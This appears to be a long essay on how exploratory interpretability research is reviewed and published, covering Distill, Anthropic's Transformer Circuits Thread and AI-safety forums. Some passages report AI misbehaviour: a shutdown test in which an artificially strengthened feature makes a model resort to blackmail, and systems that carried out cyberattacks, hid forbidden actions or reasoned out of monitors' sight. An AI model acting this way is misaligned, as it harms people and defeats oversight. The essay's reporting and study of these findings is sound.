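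The map suggested that adding a baseball to a picture of a whale would make the network see a shark. Carter and colleagues tested this by pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top answer changed to "great white shark". They then tried ten such patches on 1,000 images each, with patches of random noise for comparison, and the network gave the predicted class about two times in five. They point out that patches designed purely to fool a network work far more reliably. A benchmark of attacks would therefore have ranked theirs low, but the experiment is good evidence that the map showed something real about the network.

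### Screening, review and public comment

To submit an article, authors put it in a repository on GitHub, a website that stores code with a record of every change. They gave the reviewers access and emailed the editors, who took roughly one to four weeks to decide whether the article looked suitable. An editor then chose outside reviewers with the expertise the article needed. This stage took about one to three months, depending heavily on how fast the authors responded.

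Reviewers and editors wrote their comments as GitHub issues, which are discussion threads attached to a repository. When Distill published an article, it made the repository and reviews public. Authors whose articles were rejected could decide whether to share the reviews. In their first review of the journal's progress, Distill (2018), the editors noted that readers could follow an article from early drafts through exchanges with reviewers to later corrections. The system rebuilt the draft automatically after each change and put it at a password-protected address, so authors could show people the latest version. This gave them an advantage over authors at NeurIPS or ICML, who can only describe new pictures in a text box.

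Review was supposed to continue after publication. Any reader could open an issue, moderators kept order, and the journal could display a serious objection in the article's margin if the author did not deal with it. By 2018 readers had corrected typos, edited articles more thoroughly and started some discussions with authors. It is harder to tell how much scientific criticism this produced. A 2024 list of Distill's repositories shows four open issues for the article on curve detectors and none for *Curve Circuits*, compared with 19 for an introduction to Gaussian processes and 20 for one to graph neural networks. These counts exclude issues that authors had resolved, and tutorials probably have more readers, so the comparison is only a rough indication, but it does not suggest that readers often challenged the exploratory work.

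Two interpretability articles name some of their formal reviewers. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) combined several techniques for looking inside a network into interactive displays. It lists reviews by Qiqi Yan, Guillaume Alain and one anonymous reviewer. Yan had co-written a well-known paper on one of those techniques, attribution, which assigns credit for a network's output to parts of its input. The activation atlas article lists two anonymous reviews and one by David Bau, who had developed methods for matching neurons to concepts. The named reviewers were specialists who could tell whether a claim about neurons went beyond the evidence.

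Both articles had Distill editors among their authors. Editors could not handle their own articles, so the journal appointed an outside researcher as acting editor for each, Justin Gilmer for *Building Blocks* and Phillip Isola for the atlas. Distill eventually required acting editors to be at arm's length from the authors, which is difficult in a small field. A 2019 Distill article lists Gilmer at Google Brain, and *Building Blocks* thanks Google Brain's leaders for supporting the work. That does not mean Gilmer was lenient, but a sceptical reader would have preferred an editor less closely connected to the authors.

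Carter and colleagues credit the reviewers with "significantly improving" the atlas article. Its section on limitations is unusually frank, though the reviewers may not have been responsible for that. The map can change a great deal with the settings of the method that flattens it to two dimensions, and the wrong grid size can average away important features. Carter and colleagues also tried grouping the activations with standard clustering algorithms, but rejected these partly because the pictures were "subjectively worse and less interpretable". Most papers leave out this kind of detail, which lets readers ask whether the chosen method shows the network more accurately or only produces nicer pictures.

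### The reviewer worksheet

Reviewers used a short worksheet that its designers had revised after comments from the community. Version 0.3, which Distill froze for use, has three parts. Reviewers answered every question except the first with a score from 1 to 5.

| Part | Question | Guidance to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing the dialogue | What type of contributions does the article make? | New results are only one kind. Better explanations, conceptual progress, new interfaces and social impact also count |
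| | How significant are they? | Take the article's length into account; short articles with a narrow but valuable scope are welcome |
| Outstanding communication | Is the article well organised and focused? | |
| | Is it well written? | It should avoid needless jargon |
| | How good is the style of the diagrams and interfaces? | |
| | How much impact do the diagrams, interfaces or tools for thought have? | New abstractions, notation and analogies count |
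| | How readable is it? | Allow for the difficulty of the topic |
| Scientific correctness and integrity | Are the claims well supported? | Experiments should be well designed and fairly interpreted; conjecture is welcome if the authors label it |
| | Does it critically evaluate its limitations? | Consider whether a lay person would understand them |
| | How easy would it be to replicate or falsify the results? | Precise explanations, interactive diagrams, notebooks and open code help |
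| | Does it cite relevant work? | A narrow scope is fine if it is clear |
| | Does it show strong intellectual honesty and scientific hygiene overall? | |

The worksheet's first question matters most for exploratory work because it names conceptual progress as a contribution in its own right. A reviewer therefore cannot dismiss a correct description for contributing no method, as a conference reviewer can. The next question also helps, because reviewers judge the significance of a short report on one family of neurons by the standard for short reports. NeurIPS, by contrast, asks whether a General paper is a complete piece of work.

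Letting authors conjecture is also valuable. Exploratory researchers usually suspect more than they can show, and if reviewers penalize every unsupported idea, authors learn to leave out the most interesting ones or present them as findings. Distill's rule made authors separate conjectures from findings. "Zoom In", for example, labels its three main claims about neural networks as speculative and explains how weak the evidence is for one of them.

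The cleverest question on the form is how easily someone could replicate or falsify the result. Authors could score well before anybody had checked their result, as long as they had made it easy to check. This suits a finding that nobody predicted. But the question combines reproducing a result with testing its interpretation. A reader who runs the authors' notebook, a document that combines text with working code, may get exactly the same picture and still learn nothing about whether the authors have interpreted it correctly. Saliency maps, for example, were easy to reproduce, but the usual interpretation of many of them was wrong.

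The worksheet also didn't describe what a 1 or a 5 meant, so two reviewers could easily use the scale differently. It had no questions about how the authors had chosen their examples or how often the pattern occurred, which are what a reader of exploratory work most needs to know. A good reviewer could raise both under "well supported", but might forget to without a prompt. Five of the eleven scores were for communication, including one for the impact of the diagrams, which makes Leavitt and Morcos's warning about vivid pictures especially relevant to Distill.

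### Six comments on one paper

Distill tried a very different kind of review in 2019. In May of that year, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues had published a paper about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies them. They altered ordinary images so that a network would mistake each one for another class, then labelled each image with that wrong class. The images looked mislabelled to a person, but a new network trained on them did well on ordinary images with correct labels. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the alterations contained "non-robust features", patterns that people cannot see but that help to classify images. Many researchers had regarded the misclassifications as bugs.

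*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* caused much argument online, and Distill's editors decided to organise the discussion. They invited comments from researchers already working on the results and from other experts, and gave the original team a chance to respond before publication. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collected six comments with replies. Some commenters spent weeks repeating experiments and running new ones, and some changed their minds more than once.

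Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, looked for a more ordinary explanation. Perhaps the alterations also smuggled in faint traces of robust features, the visible kind that people use too. Suppose a feature f(x) equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and let the label y be 1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog". If the experimenter assigns the labels at random, the feature says nothing about them:

E[f(x) · y] = 0

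The attack then pushes each image x slightly towards its assigned label, giving an altered image x′, and this can create a small correlation:

E[f(x′) · y] > 0

A network could learn from that correlation without using any non-robust features. Goh calculated that robust features could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the random-label version of the experiment.

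Ilyas and colleagues had also run a version that guarded against this leakage by giving all images of one class the same wrong label. The visible features still matched the original class, so a network that relied on them would have learned the wrong answers. Goh found no evidence of leakage in this version. The main result therefore held, and readers learned which of the two experiments to rely on.

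Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, raised a different objection by constructing adversarial examples that taught a new network nothing useful about ordinary images, which showed that at least some adversarial examples are just bugs. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had never meant to deny this, although their title made the misunderstanding easy. They listed that denial as a "non-claim", added a second non-claim about the role of the dataset, and promised to clarify the paper on both. They also added Nakkiran's examples to their own plot of how well adversarial examples fool other networks against how much a new network can learn from them, and the new point fit the existing trend.

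Goh and Nakkiran were both sceptical at first, but each independently reimplemented the central experiment and reproduced its result. None of the commenters' replication attempts failed. The original researchers had made replication easier by releasing their code, models and datasets.

This is probably the best reviewing Distill ever organised, and it went far beyond what a conference could ask of a reviewer. It also had unusual advantages, because the paper was already famous, it made a claim that many people wanted to dispute, and its central experiment would either work or not. The commenters also benefited, since each comment was a publication that other people could cite. The editors later concluded that reviewers will spend "orders of magnitude more energy" when their review matters to the community and counts as a scientific contribution. That seems right, but it does not help with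 the many papers that nobody is disputing.

### The Circuits thread

In 2018 Distill's editors worried that their high standards might encourage authors to hold back early results until the work was mature. The Circuits thread, which opened with "Zoom In" in March 2020, was an open attempt to lower those standards. It was open to short articles on individual circuits or small families of features, which readers were to treat as early-stage exploratory research. Experts from neighbouring fields would contribute critical commentary between the articles. Authors and readers could talk in a Slack channel, which had more than 300 members in 2020, about 20 of them active.

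The thread also changed who decided what to publish. Anyone could suggest an article in the channel, and the people who had already written for the thread chose whether to include it. An uninvolved editor stepped in only if they disagreed with each other. This was more like admission to a research group than peer review. It made sense for work that few outsiders understood, but it meant that the people judging articles about circuits already believed in studying circuits.

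Nine articles appeared, and ML Anthology, a catalogue of machine learning papers, dates at least four of them to 2021. One of these describes high-low frequency detectors, neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. "Zoom In" had already sketched these detectors in March 2020, so even a short article in a deliberately informal format could apparently take many months.

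According to its contents page, the thread would present articles and comments in chronological order, but it has nine articles and no separate comments. The group did receive criticism in other ways. Olah and colleagues thank members of the Slack channel for detailed feedback, and neuroscientists had challenged their methods. But later readers can't find those objections beside the article with the group's answers, as they can in the adversarial examples discussion.

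Distill ran both experiments within a year, and Olah was heavily involved in each, so the difference probably comes from the subject. Many researchers had a view about whether adversarial examples were bugs, and two of them set out to show that the surprising result was wrong. Far fewer had reason to care whether one layer of InceptionV1 contained high-low frequency detectors. Few researchers will have reason to care about many exploratory findings when they first appear, so a system that relies on volunteers to object will tend to leave those findings unchallenged.

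### Why the editors stopped

Distill published very little. By August 2018 it had 12 papers. These did well, averaging 23 citations each, and the journal had attracted over a million readers. ML Anthology's *Distill 2019* lists eight more papers for 2019. Distill's front page shows 30 articles in all, counting each thread as one and excluding two editorials.

Much of the reason was that authors needed so much help. Few researchers could both do the science and design an interactive article, so the editors taught them. In 2018 the editors estimated that this took 20 to 80 hours per article, all of it unpaid and on top of their jobs. The editors were also perfectionists. That year they received 59 entries for a prize they had announced, some of them whole lecture series, and by August they had not managed to award it.

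After spending weeks mentoring an author, an editor also had to decide whether to reject the article. The editors described this as paralysing, and some authors waited a long time for a clear answer. In August 2018 the journal dropped its mentoring policy and began to judge complete submissions as they stood. Some mentoring seems to have continued, because Greydanus, whose article appeared in 2019, describes editors who spent a lot of time teaching the skills it needed. Writing and review each took about twice as long as for a conference paper.

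Greydanus's case also shows how quickly the roles of author and editor came to overlap. Olah helped with the article and is its co-author, and Greydanus later helped to draft the editors' closing statement. None of this was improper. Co-authorship is a fair reward for an editor who spends tens of hours on an article, and the editors believed it would have created healthier incentives. But it also gives the editor a stake in the decision to publish, and outsiders may not trust that decision even if a colleague makes it.

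Some outsiders accused Distill of promoting its own editors, and the editors responded by holding back several of their own articles that they thought readers would have valued. The suspicion is understandable, since Olah or Carter wrote or co-wrote 13 of the 30 articles on the front page, including most of the journal's exploratory interpretability work, such as the activation atlas and the Circuits thread. The editors' defence is that very few people wanted to make this kind of article and that most of them were running the journal. This is believable, and the articles are good. But because so much of this work came from editors, Distill's record is little evidence of whether its process would have worked for exploratory researchers with no connection to them.

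In July 2021 the editors announced a one-year hiatus, which has since become indefinite. Several volunteers had burned out, which the editors attributed in their closing statement to conflicting goals and standards they could not meet. They wanted to support authors but had to reject them, and they wanted to write for the journal but also to keep it independent. Review had become slow and much like review elsewhere, and they were no longer sure it was worth the authors' time. They considered handing the journal over but preferred to preserve it as it was, and they worried that a half-hearted Distill might discourage someone else from starting a better journal.

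By then the editors had also stopped believing in Distill's founding theory. They now thought that open-minded institutions would take a good article seriously wherever it appeared, and that Distill's status as a journal had not swayed conservative ones. This is an impression, and they give no figures for it. Many of them had jobs at leading laboratories, and a graduate student looking for a first post might have noticed that journal status made more of a difference. The editors also thought that good articles were scarce because they demanded so much effort and a rare mix of skills, a problem that a venue could not fix. That explanation fits the rest of the journal's history. Distill's reputation has lasted, and Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) holds it up as a model for making technical research understandable.

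### The case for self-publication

Distill's editors concluded that most papers would be better self-published, either on a dedicated website or on a future equivalent of a preprint server for interactive work. Self-publication is fast, and authors can choose their own format and don't have to fit a journal's scope. A separate website can also serve as neutral ground for authors from different institutions, which had been one of Distill's selling points.

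They also argued that authors get better criticism when they arrange it themselves. In formal review, authors have the most at stake but almost no control over the process, and overworked reviewers have no reason to hurry. Authors who ask colleagues for comments can speed up the process, and the colleagues can focus on helping because they aren't deciding whether the paper gets published.

In the closing statement, the editors concede that journal review can catch errors and results that do not reproduce, save readers time by filtering papers, give junior researchers feedback they could not get elsewhere, and make rival groups answer each other's criticisms. They add that double-blind review may make publishing fairer. But they suggest that journals may be an inefficient way to get these benefits. They doubt that ordinary review catches many errors, and they note that most papers are read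 by only a handful of specialists, the same people who would review them. They would prefer reviewers to concentrate on important or controversial papers.

The adversarial examples discussion supports this last idea, but a paper can get special attention only after someone notices that it is important. For exploratory work that may take years, and conference reviewers have a poor record of predicting which good papers will change a field. Meanwhile, other researchers may build on a mistaken interpretation that no critic has had a reason to examine. An ordinary referee would not always catch the mistake, but at least has to read the paper.

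The argument about informal review depends even more on who the author is. "Zoom In" thanks dozens of people for comments and support, including researchers at several leading laboratories. An established group can assemble a better panel of reviewers than most journals can, but a student at a little-known university may not be able to persuade anyone to read a draft. Readers also see the author's name and employer before they read the paper, and without an editor's selection to guide them, they will probably rely on both. Colleagues can also be too kind. The reviewer who found the gap between definition and measurement in *Interpretability in the Wild* was working for a conference that could have rejected the paper, so Wang et al. had to respond.

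The editors' conclusion therefore suits people like themselves best. They had an audience, expert friends and the ability to build their own web pages, so a journal brought them little except extra work and accusations of favouritism. They allowed for exceptions where a central venue should survive, and a newcomer with a strange finding and no contacts seems to be a good candidate. Olah and several former collaborators followed their own advice before the end of 2021 by starting the Transformer Circuits Thread on their own website.

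## How the Transformer Circuits Thread publishes without a journal

The Transformer Circuits Thread is a website where the AI company Anthropic publishes its interpretability research. It opened in December 2021, five months after Distill's editors announced their hiatus. On the home page, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the team explains that it would previously have submitted such work to Distill, but decided to follow the example of David Ha, a researcher who simply made websites for research projects. The thread is named after Distill's Circuits thread, which studied image classifiers, but it focuses on transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. The team aimed to turn a transformer into something like a computer program that people could read.

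The thread has no outside editor and no acceptance decision. Anthropic's researchers write an article, colleagues read it, and the company puts it online. A venue normally makes work public, filters it, improves it and certifies it. This process does the first about as well as any could, but the team has had to improvise ways to do the other three.

### Papers, notes and updates

The long papers look much like journal articles, with related work, appendices and a statement of who did what, but they have no page limit. In the first, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) analyzed transformers with no more than two layers and called the results "very preliminary steps". In the same week Anthropic posted exercises, some very rough video talks and descriptions of two software tools, which few conferences would have had a way to publish.

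Shorter articles carry a label such as "a preliminary note" or "an informal note". One such article, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), reports preliminary findings on unwanted connections between features in very small models.

The smallest items go into a series called Circuits Updates. A typical one is a check by Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, on one of the team's own long papers. The paper had compared the features that become active when Claude reads the same text in two languages, measuring their similarity as

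overlap = (features active in both) / (features active in either)

Jermyn and Gurnee noticed that the overlap rose as the texts got longer. The model might build up a fuller understanding as it reads, or the measure might have been picking up noise and features unrelated to meaning. To find out, they compared the first and last sentences, which have the same average length, of matching English and French paragraphs. The last sentences overlapped more. When the sentences were unrelated, the last ones overlapped less, so accumulated noise seems an unlikely explanation. This finding is too small for a paper, but anyone relying on the original result would want to know it.

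The updates have never been very regular, though Jermyn and Gurnee's issue still describes them as monthly. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated relay of the site's feed, lists 19 issues between May 2023 and June 2026, or one every two months, and on two occasions five months passed without one. The issues have also become shorter. The April 2024 issue had nine items, including job advertisements, a training recipe, an essay on an obsolete theory of heat and a reading list of other groups' work, while several recent issues contain a single note.

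### The lab-meeting request

In the abstract of the first issue, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates May 2023* (2023), the team explains that some items are early versions of work it expects to publish, and others are minor points it is "unlikely to ever write a paper about". Since at least the January 2024 issue, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the team has also asked readers in the introduction to treat the results like those of "a colleague sharing some thoughts or preliminary experiments" at a lab meeting, not as a mature paper.

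When a colleague shares an idea at a lab meeting, most scientists take it seriously, expect some of it to be wrong, and check it before building a project on it. Anyone who cites an update should presumably do the same, telling readers that the result is preliminary and looking for a later paper that confirms or replaces it.

An update is only partly like a lab meeting talk. People at a lab meeting can interrupt, and they usually know which speakers are careful. What they hear also tends to stay within the lab, whereas an update is a permanent public page from one of the best-known groups in the field.

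The request also covers items of very different quality. In Anthropic's April *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jack Lindsey used several kinds of control to test whether changing the strength of a feature affected a model more than other changes of the same size. In the same issue, Olah and three colleagues proposed a new way to train sparse autoencoders, tried it briefly and reported that the features seemed about as good as usual "at first glance". Because both items come under the same disclaimer, readers have to judge the strength of each result from its wording, which is careful in both cases.

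### Editors inside the company

Since at least July 2025, many updates have named an editor as well as authors. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Adam Jermyn edited a July note by Olah, and Joshua Batson edited a September note by Jermyn and Gurnee. The editors are on the same team as the authors, and they take turns. In the 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Harish Kamath edited a May note by Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), and Nick Turner edited a June note that Kamath had helped to write (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026).

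A colleague who knows the tools can catch mistakes that an outsider would miss, and naming the editor gives that person a reason to be careful. But Anthropic does not explain in these updates what the editors check or whether they can block a note. Turner and Kamath also edited each other's work in consecutive months, which is normal within a team but falls short of the arm's-length editing that Distill eventually required. The October 2026 update, a short announcement of a longer post elsewhere, names no editor.

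### Outside comments on "Toy Models of Superposition"

The long papers have sometimes had a much stronger check. In September 2022 the team published "Toy Models of Superposition", which studied superposition in tiny networks. The researchers had discussed early results with people at other institutions. They invited some of these people to comment and printed the comments at the end of the paper, several with replies. They modeled this partly on Distill's discussion of adversarial examples. The paper now has ten comments, including one by two of its own authors.

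Five are replications. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, Tom McGrath of DeepMind, Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI, Spencer Becker-Kahn of the Future of Humanity Institute, and Marius Hobbhahn, a doctoral student at Tübingen, each repeated part of the work. The Anthropic team says the outside researchers wrote their own code from the description in an early draft. This makes the replications much better evidence than rerunning Anthropic's code, because a bug in that code would not have carried over. All five got matching results, and Wu and Mossing found the work surprisingly easy to repeat.

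Some commenters also found things the authors had missed. McGrath solved the smallest case exactly. It has two features, x₁ and x₂, which the network must squeeze into one number h and then recover:

h = W₁x₁ + W₂x₂, and output i = max(0, Wᵢh)

The Anthropic team had found networks that kept only one feature, and others that stored both by giving them opposite weights, such as 1 and −1. McGrath found a third possibility, with both weights near 1/√2. Then h = (x₁ + x₂)/√2, and both outputs equal (x₁ + x₂)/2, the average of the two features, so the outputs don't distinguish one feature from the other. This happens when both features matter and are often active. The original team replied that they hadn't realised this could occur unless the features were correlated.

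Fred Zhang, a doctoral student at Berkeley, explained a pattern that the team had only observed. The paper defines the share of a dimension that feature i gets as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Wᵢ is the feature's list of weights and Ŵᵢ is the same list scaled to length one. With the opposite weights 1 and −1, each feature gets 1/(1 + 1), or half a dimension, and the two halves add up to the one dimension available. The team had noticed that the shares seemed to add up in this way whenever the network packed its features efficiently. Zhang pointed out that when the features are well spread out, Dᵢ is roughly the same as the leverage score, a quantity from linear algebra. Leverage scores always add up to the number of independent dimensions.

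Other comments addressed whether the results hold in other settings. Sachan found that the boundaries between kinds of solution looked quite different when the network used another activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's total input into its output. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the company Conjecture made artificial data with known features, and a sparse autoencoder recovered those features almost exactly. Their first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive. A year later, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer (*Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023).

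Neel Nanda's comment describes the most serious test of the paper's assumption that features correspond to directions in a network's activations. Another group had trained a transformer on the board game Othello and could read the state of the board from its activations, but only with a nonlinear method. This looked like evidence against the assumption. Olah predicted that a linear method would work if someone found the right features. Nanda, who had independently reached the same idea, found them. The model plays both sides, and it represents each square as "mine" or "my opponent's" instead of black or white. Nanda stresses that Olah's prediction went against the evidence at the time and could easily have failed.

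These comments probably helped the paper more than three conference reviews would have. But the authors chose the commenters from people they were already talking to, and none of them seems to have tried to prove the paper wrong, as Goh and Nakkiran did at Distill. The experiments were also unusually easy to check, since anyone can train a tiny network on an ordinary computer. An uninvited outsider later trained such networks and, in a code companion also called *Toy Models of Superposition* (2024), describes setting out to replicate every plot in the paper.

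It is also hard to stay an outsider in a field this small. Nanda had been a main author on the thread's first paper. Jermyn, who commented on "Toy Models" as an independent researcher, had joined Anthropic's team by 2024. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) lists Wu, Mossing and another commenter, Evan Hubinger, as Anthropic authors. Their replications were independent at the time, but Anthropic could not ask them for another independent replication now.

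Some papers have invited comments, but these were never required. The first long paper had a comments section. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023), the follow-up to "Toy Models", also had one, which included a comment from Olah, a co-author. The home page includes no commitment to publish comments with later papers, so readers can't count on them. The updates of September 2025 and of May, June and October 2026 have none.

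### Which features will steer a model?

In the May 2026 update, for example, a note by Goel and colleagues starts from a practical problem in interpreting features. Researchers usually work out what a feature means from the text that activates it most strongly and the output words it directly promotes, but two features can look the same on both counts and still affect the model differently.

Goel and colleagues give the example of a prompt asking for the colour of grass. Two features in the model, A and B, respond to the word "green" and promote words for green. The researchers tested them by steering, which means changing a feature's strength to see what the model does. Suppressing feature B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing feature A had no effect.

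They then used a measure called TWERA to find which later features each one feeds into. TWERA weights the strength of the connection between two features by how the two are active together in real text. Feature A fed into features for hexadecimal colour codes, such as #6dbe5b. Feature B fed into more general features for naming colours, including one that makes the model output "green". To test whether A is about colour codes, they asked the model for the hex value of green. Suppressing A changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

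To see whether this generalises, they collected ten groups of three to five features. The features in each group looked alike, but only one of them steered the model on a given prompt. They asked a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, to rank the features in each group from most to least likely to be that one, and scored the position of the correct feature as

normalised rank = (rank − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

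A score of 0 means that Opus always put the correct feature first. Random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information given to Opus about each feature | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus output words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating text, plus later features it feeds into | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With the usual information, Opus did only slightly better than chance. The later features helped, but in a group of four, the improvement from the first row to the last would move the correct feature only from an average position of about 2.4 to about 2.1. Goel and colleagues call the gain modest and the problem "far from solved".

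In Goel and colleagues' last example, a test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the test and refuses to take part. The researchers found several features related to desperation, but only one fed into features about acting on it. Of these candidates, only that one made the model resort to blackmail when strengthened.

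A conference reviewer would probably have asked first about the sample. Opus ranked each group between six and ten times with the features in different orders, but there were only ten groups. If Opus had moved the correct feature from last place to first in just one group, the average over groups would have fallen by 0.1, more than the gain from adding later features to the activating text. The reviewer would have wanted error bars and the results for each group.

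The reviewer should also ask how the team picked the groups. Goel and colleagues deliberately chose features that look alike, so it is unsurprising that the usual descriptions barely beat chance. The comparison between the rows is still fair, but the first row is weak evidence of how well those descriptions work for ordinary features. The reviewer might also ask for a simpler baseline. With five candidates, a researcher can steer each one and see what happens. Predicting the answer saves effort only when there are hundreds or thousands of candidates, a case the note does not cover.

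A NeurIPS reviewer could reasonably have criticized the note for limited evaluation. The missing experiments would make its table more convincing, but they would add less to the colour-code example, which is the note's best evidence even though it is only one case. In that example, Goel and colleagues used the connections to predict a prompt on which an apparently inactive feature would matter, and the prediction was correct.

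### What outsiders cannot check

The obvious objection to the thread is that Anthropic judges its own work. Its staff choose the question, do the research, edit the article and publish it. The company has an interest in appearing to understand its models, and outsiders can't see which results it left out. Conferences can't see unpublished results either, but they can reject a paper. Even honest researchers can miss problems, because exploratory work depends on choosing which patterns to follow and which examples to show, and colleagues who use the same tools are likely to share blind spots.

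Many of the results also concern models whose internals outsiders cannot access. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 multiple-choice questions. It answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1 percent when they added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer. Suppressing a single feature related to refusal brought accuracy back to 93 percent. An outsider with the questions and access to the model could check the first two figures, but only Anthropic can check the third, because doing so requires intervening on the model's internals. Outside groups have repeated the company's circuit-tracing methods on open models, which tests the methods but not the findings about Claude.

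Some recent updates avoid this problem. Der and colleagues used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which anyone can download, and a large public collection of chats. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations averaged over a whole turn of conversation, instead of on one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so that researchers would have far fewer features to read. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, preferred the new features as a complete description of a turn 77 percent of the time. But it identified the right turn out of ten 74 percent of the time using the new features, compared with 95 percent using the ordinary ones. Der and colleagues report the unfavorable result as plainly as the favorable one, and an outsider could repeat both tests.

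Readers can also miss the disclaimer, because it is at the top of the page and items can have their own links that skip past it. The suggested citation for "Toy Models of Superposition" lists the Transformer Circuits Thread as the journal. If people cite updates the same way, an afternoon's experiment and a long paper with five replications will look alike in a list of references. People seem especially likely to drop the qualifications from the blackmail example. "Anthropic found a desperation feature that makes Claude blackmail people" is easy to remember, but it omits that researchers had to strengthen the feature artificially and that the model otherwise generally refused.

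### The change of priorities in December 2026

A company's research site also follows the company's priorities. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3, 2026 that these had changed. The team's main aim had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new research that describes a model's thinking at different levels of abstraction.

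Lindsey gives several reasons. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who monitor a model by reading its output may miss problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out the steps. AI systems have also misbehaved seriously, including by carrying out cyberattacks on real people and systems and trying to hide forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time, and interpretability is a natural way to find out.

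These are good reasons, and they don't rule out exploration. The team still lists basic science among its directions, and an investigator who examines a model after an incident often has no fixed hypothesis, though someone has already decided which behaviour is worth explaining. But it is hard to see how studying curve detectors would have helped safety work within 18 months, and a researcher at Anthropic would probably find a similar project harder to justify today.

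This matters more because the field is small. In April 2024 Anthropic estimated that mechanistic interpretability had perhaps 50 full-time positions, 17 of them on its own team. Google DeepMind's team has made a similar change, which Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. When two such groups turn away from a subject within about a year, few people may be left to study it.

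Anthropic would set its researchers' priorities even if they sent every paper to a journal. But a journal can keep publishing curiosity-driven work from other people after one employer loses interest, while the thread mostly publishes what Anthropic's team and its collaborators are working on.

### Speed and small findings

The best argument for the thread is that much of its content would otherwise never have appeared. The training recipe in the April 2024 update is a good example. Tom Conerly and colleagues described how they now trained sparse autoencoders, down to the learning rate, the batch size and the starting values. They admitted that they had not tested every choice separately and had chosen one setting "in an unprincipled way". Their most important change was to the penalty that keeps most features inactive, which became

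λ Σ |fᵢ| ‖dᵢ‖

where fᵢ and dᵢ are again a feature's strength and direction, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In the earlier version every direction had to have length one. Without that rule, a penalty on fᵢ alone would be easy to dodge, because the autoencoder could halve fᵢ and double the length of dᵢ without changing the result. Multiplying the two closes the loophole. A reviewer would rightly have asked for an ablation of each choice, but other groups training autoencoders could use the recipe straight away.

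Updates can also bring in other people's ideas quickly. In July 2026 the team published the Jacobian lens, a method for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. Researchers elsewhere posted an improvement, the R-lens, on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) had published a version in *Circuits Updates* that combined the R-lens with their own improvements. This took about as long as NeurIPS takes to decide on one paper. The original method averages over many positions in a text, some of which add a lot of noise. The new version groups similar activations and learns to discard the groups that give poor readings. Ayonrinde and Lindsey also released the code and a demonstration on an open model.

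Publishing quickly also lets mistakes spread quickly, and the request to treat results like those shared at a lab meeting is a fairly weak protection against that. Quick publication still seems worthwhile for small technical findings, because a group that tries a training recipe will soon notice if it doesn't work. Readers outside Anthropic have no such test for claims about why Claude behaves as it does, so it is a real loss when those claims are published without invited comments.

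The benefits also go mainly to people Anthropic employs or invites. The thread has no open call for submissions, though its home page mentions possible collaborations with other institutions, and Ayonrinde's project was part of the Anthropic Fellows Program. The researchers behind the R-lens had a small, useful result of the kind Circuits Updates is meant to publish, but they posted it on a forum.

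## How forum posts are published, criticized and remembered

LessWrong, where outside researchers posted the R-lens, is a discussion site that began in 2009 and covers subjects from human reasoning to AI. The same team runs the AI Alignment Forum, a smaller and more selective site for research on making powerful AI systems act in line with human values. The two sites share a database, and everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong. Interpretability researchers use both to publish anything from rough ideas to long reports with experiments. Readers comment below each post, and anyone can read the discussion.

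### A forum in place of a journal

The Alignment Forum opened on 29 October 2018 after a trial that began in July, according to the EA Forum's reference page *AI Alignment Forum*. Its founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal. The EA Forum page quotes their view that a forum could offer "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review" and so help the field develop good standards and methods. The Alignment Forum's 2021 *Welcome & FAQ!* lists the advantages as immediate publication, ratings from many readers, and easy sharing by link.

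The FAQ also offers authors the rule of thumb that a thought is welcome if they would mention it to a colleague in their lab or at a research workshop. An unexplained pattern in a few neurons easily qualifies. Anthropic similarly asks readers to treat its updates like remarks at a lab meeting, but the FAQ's rule is about what authors may post.

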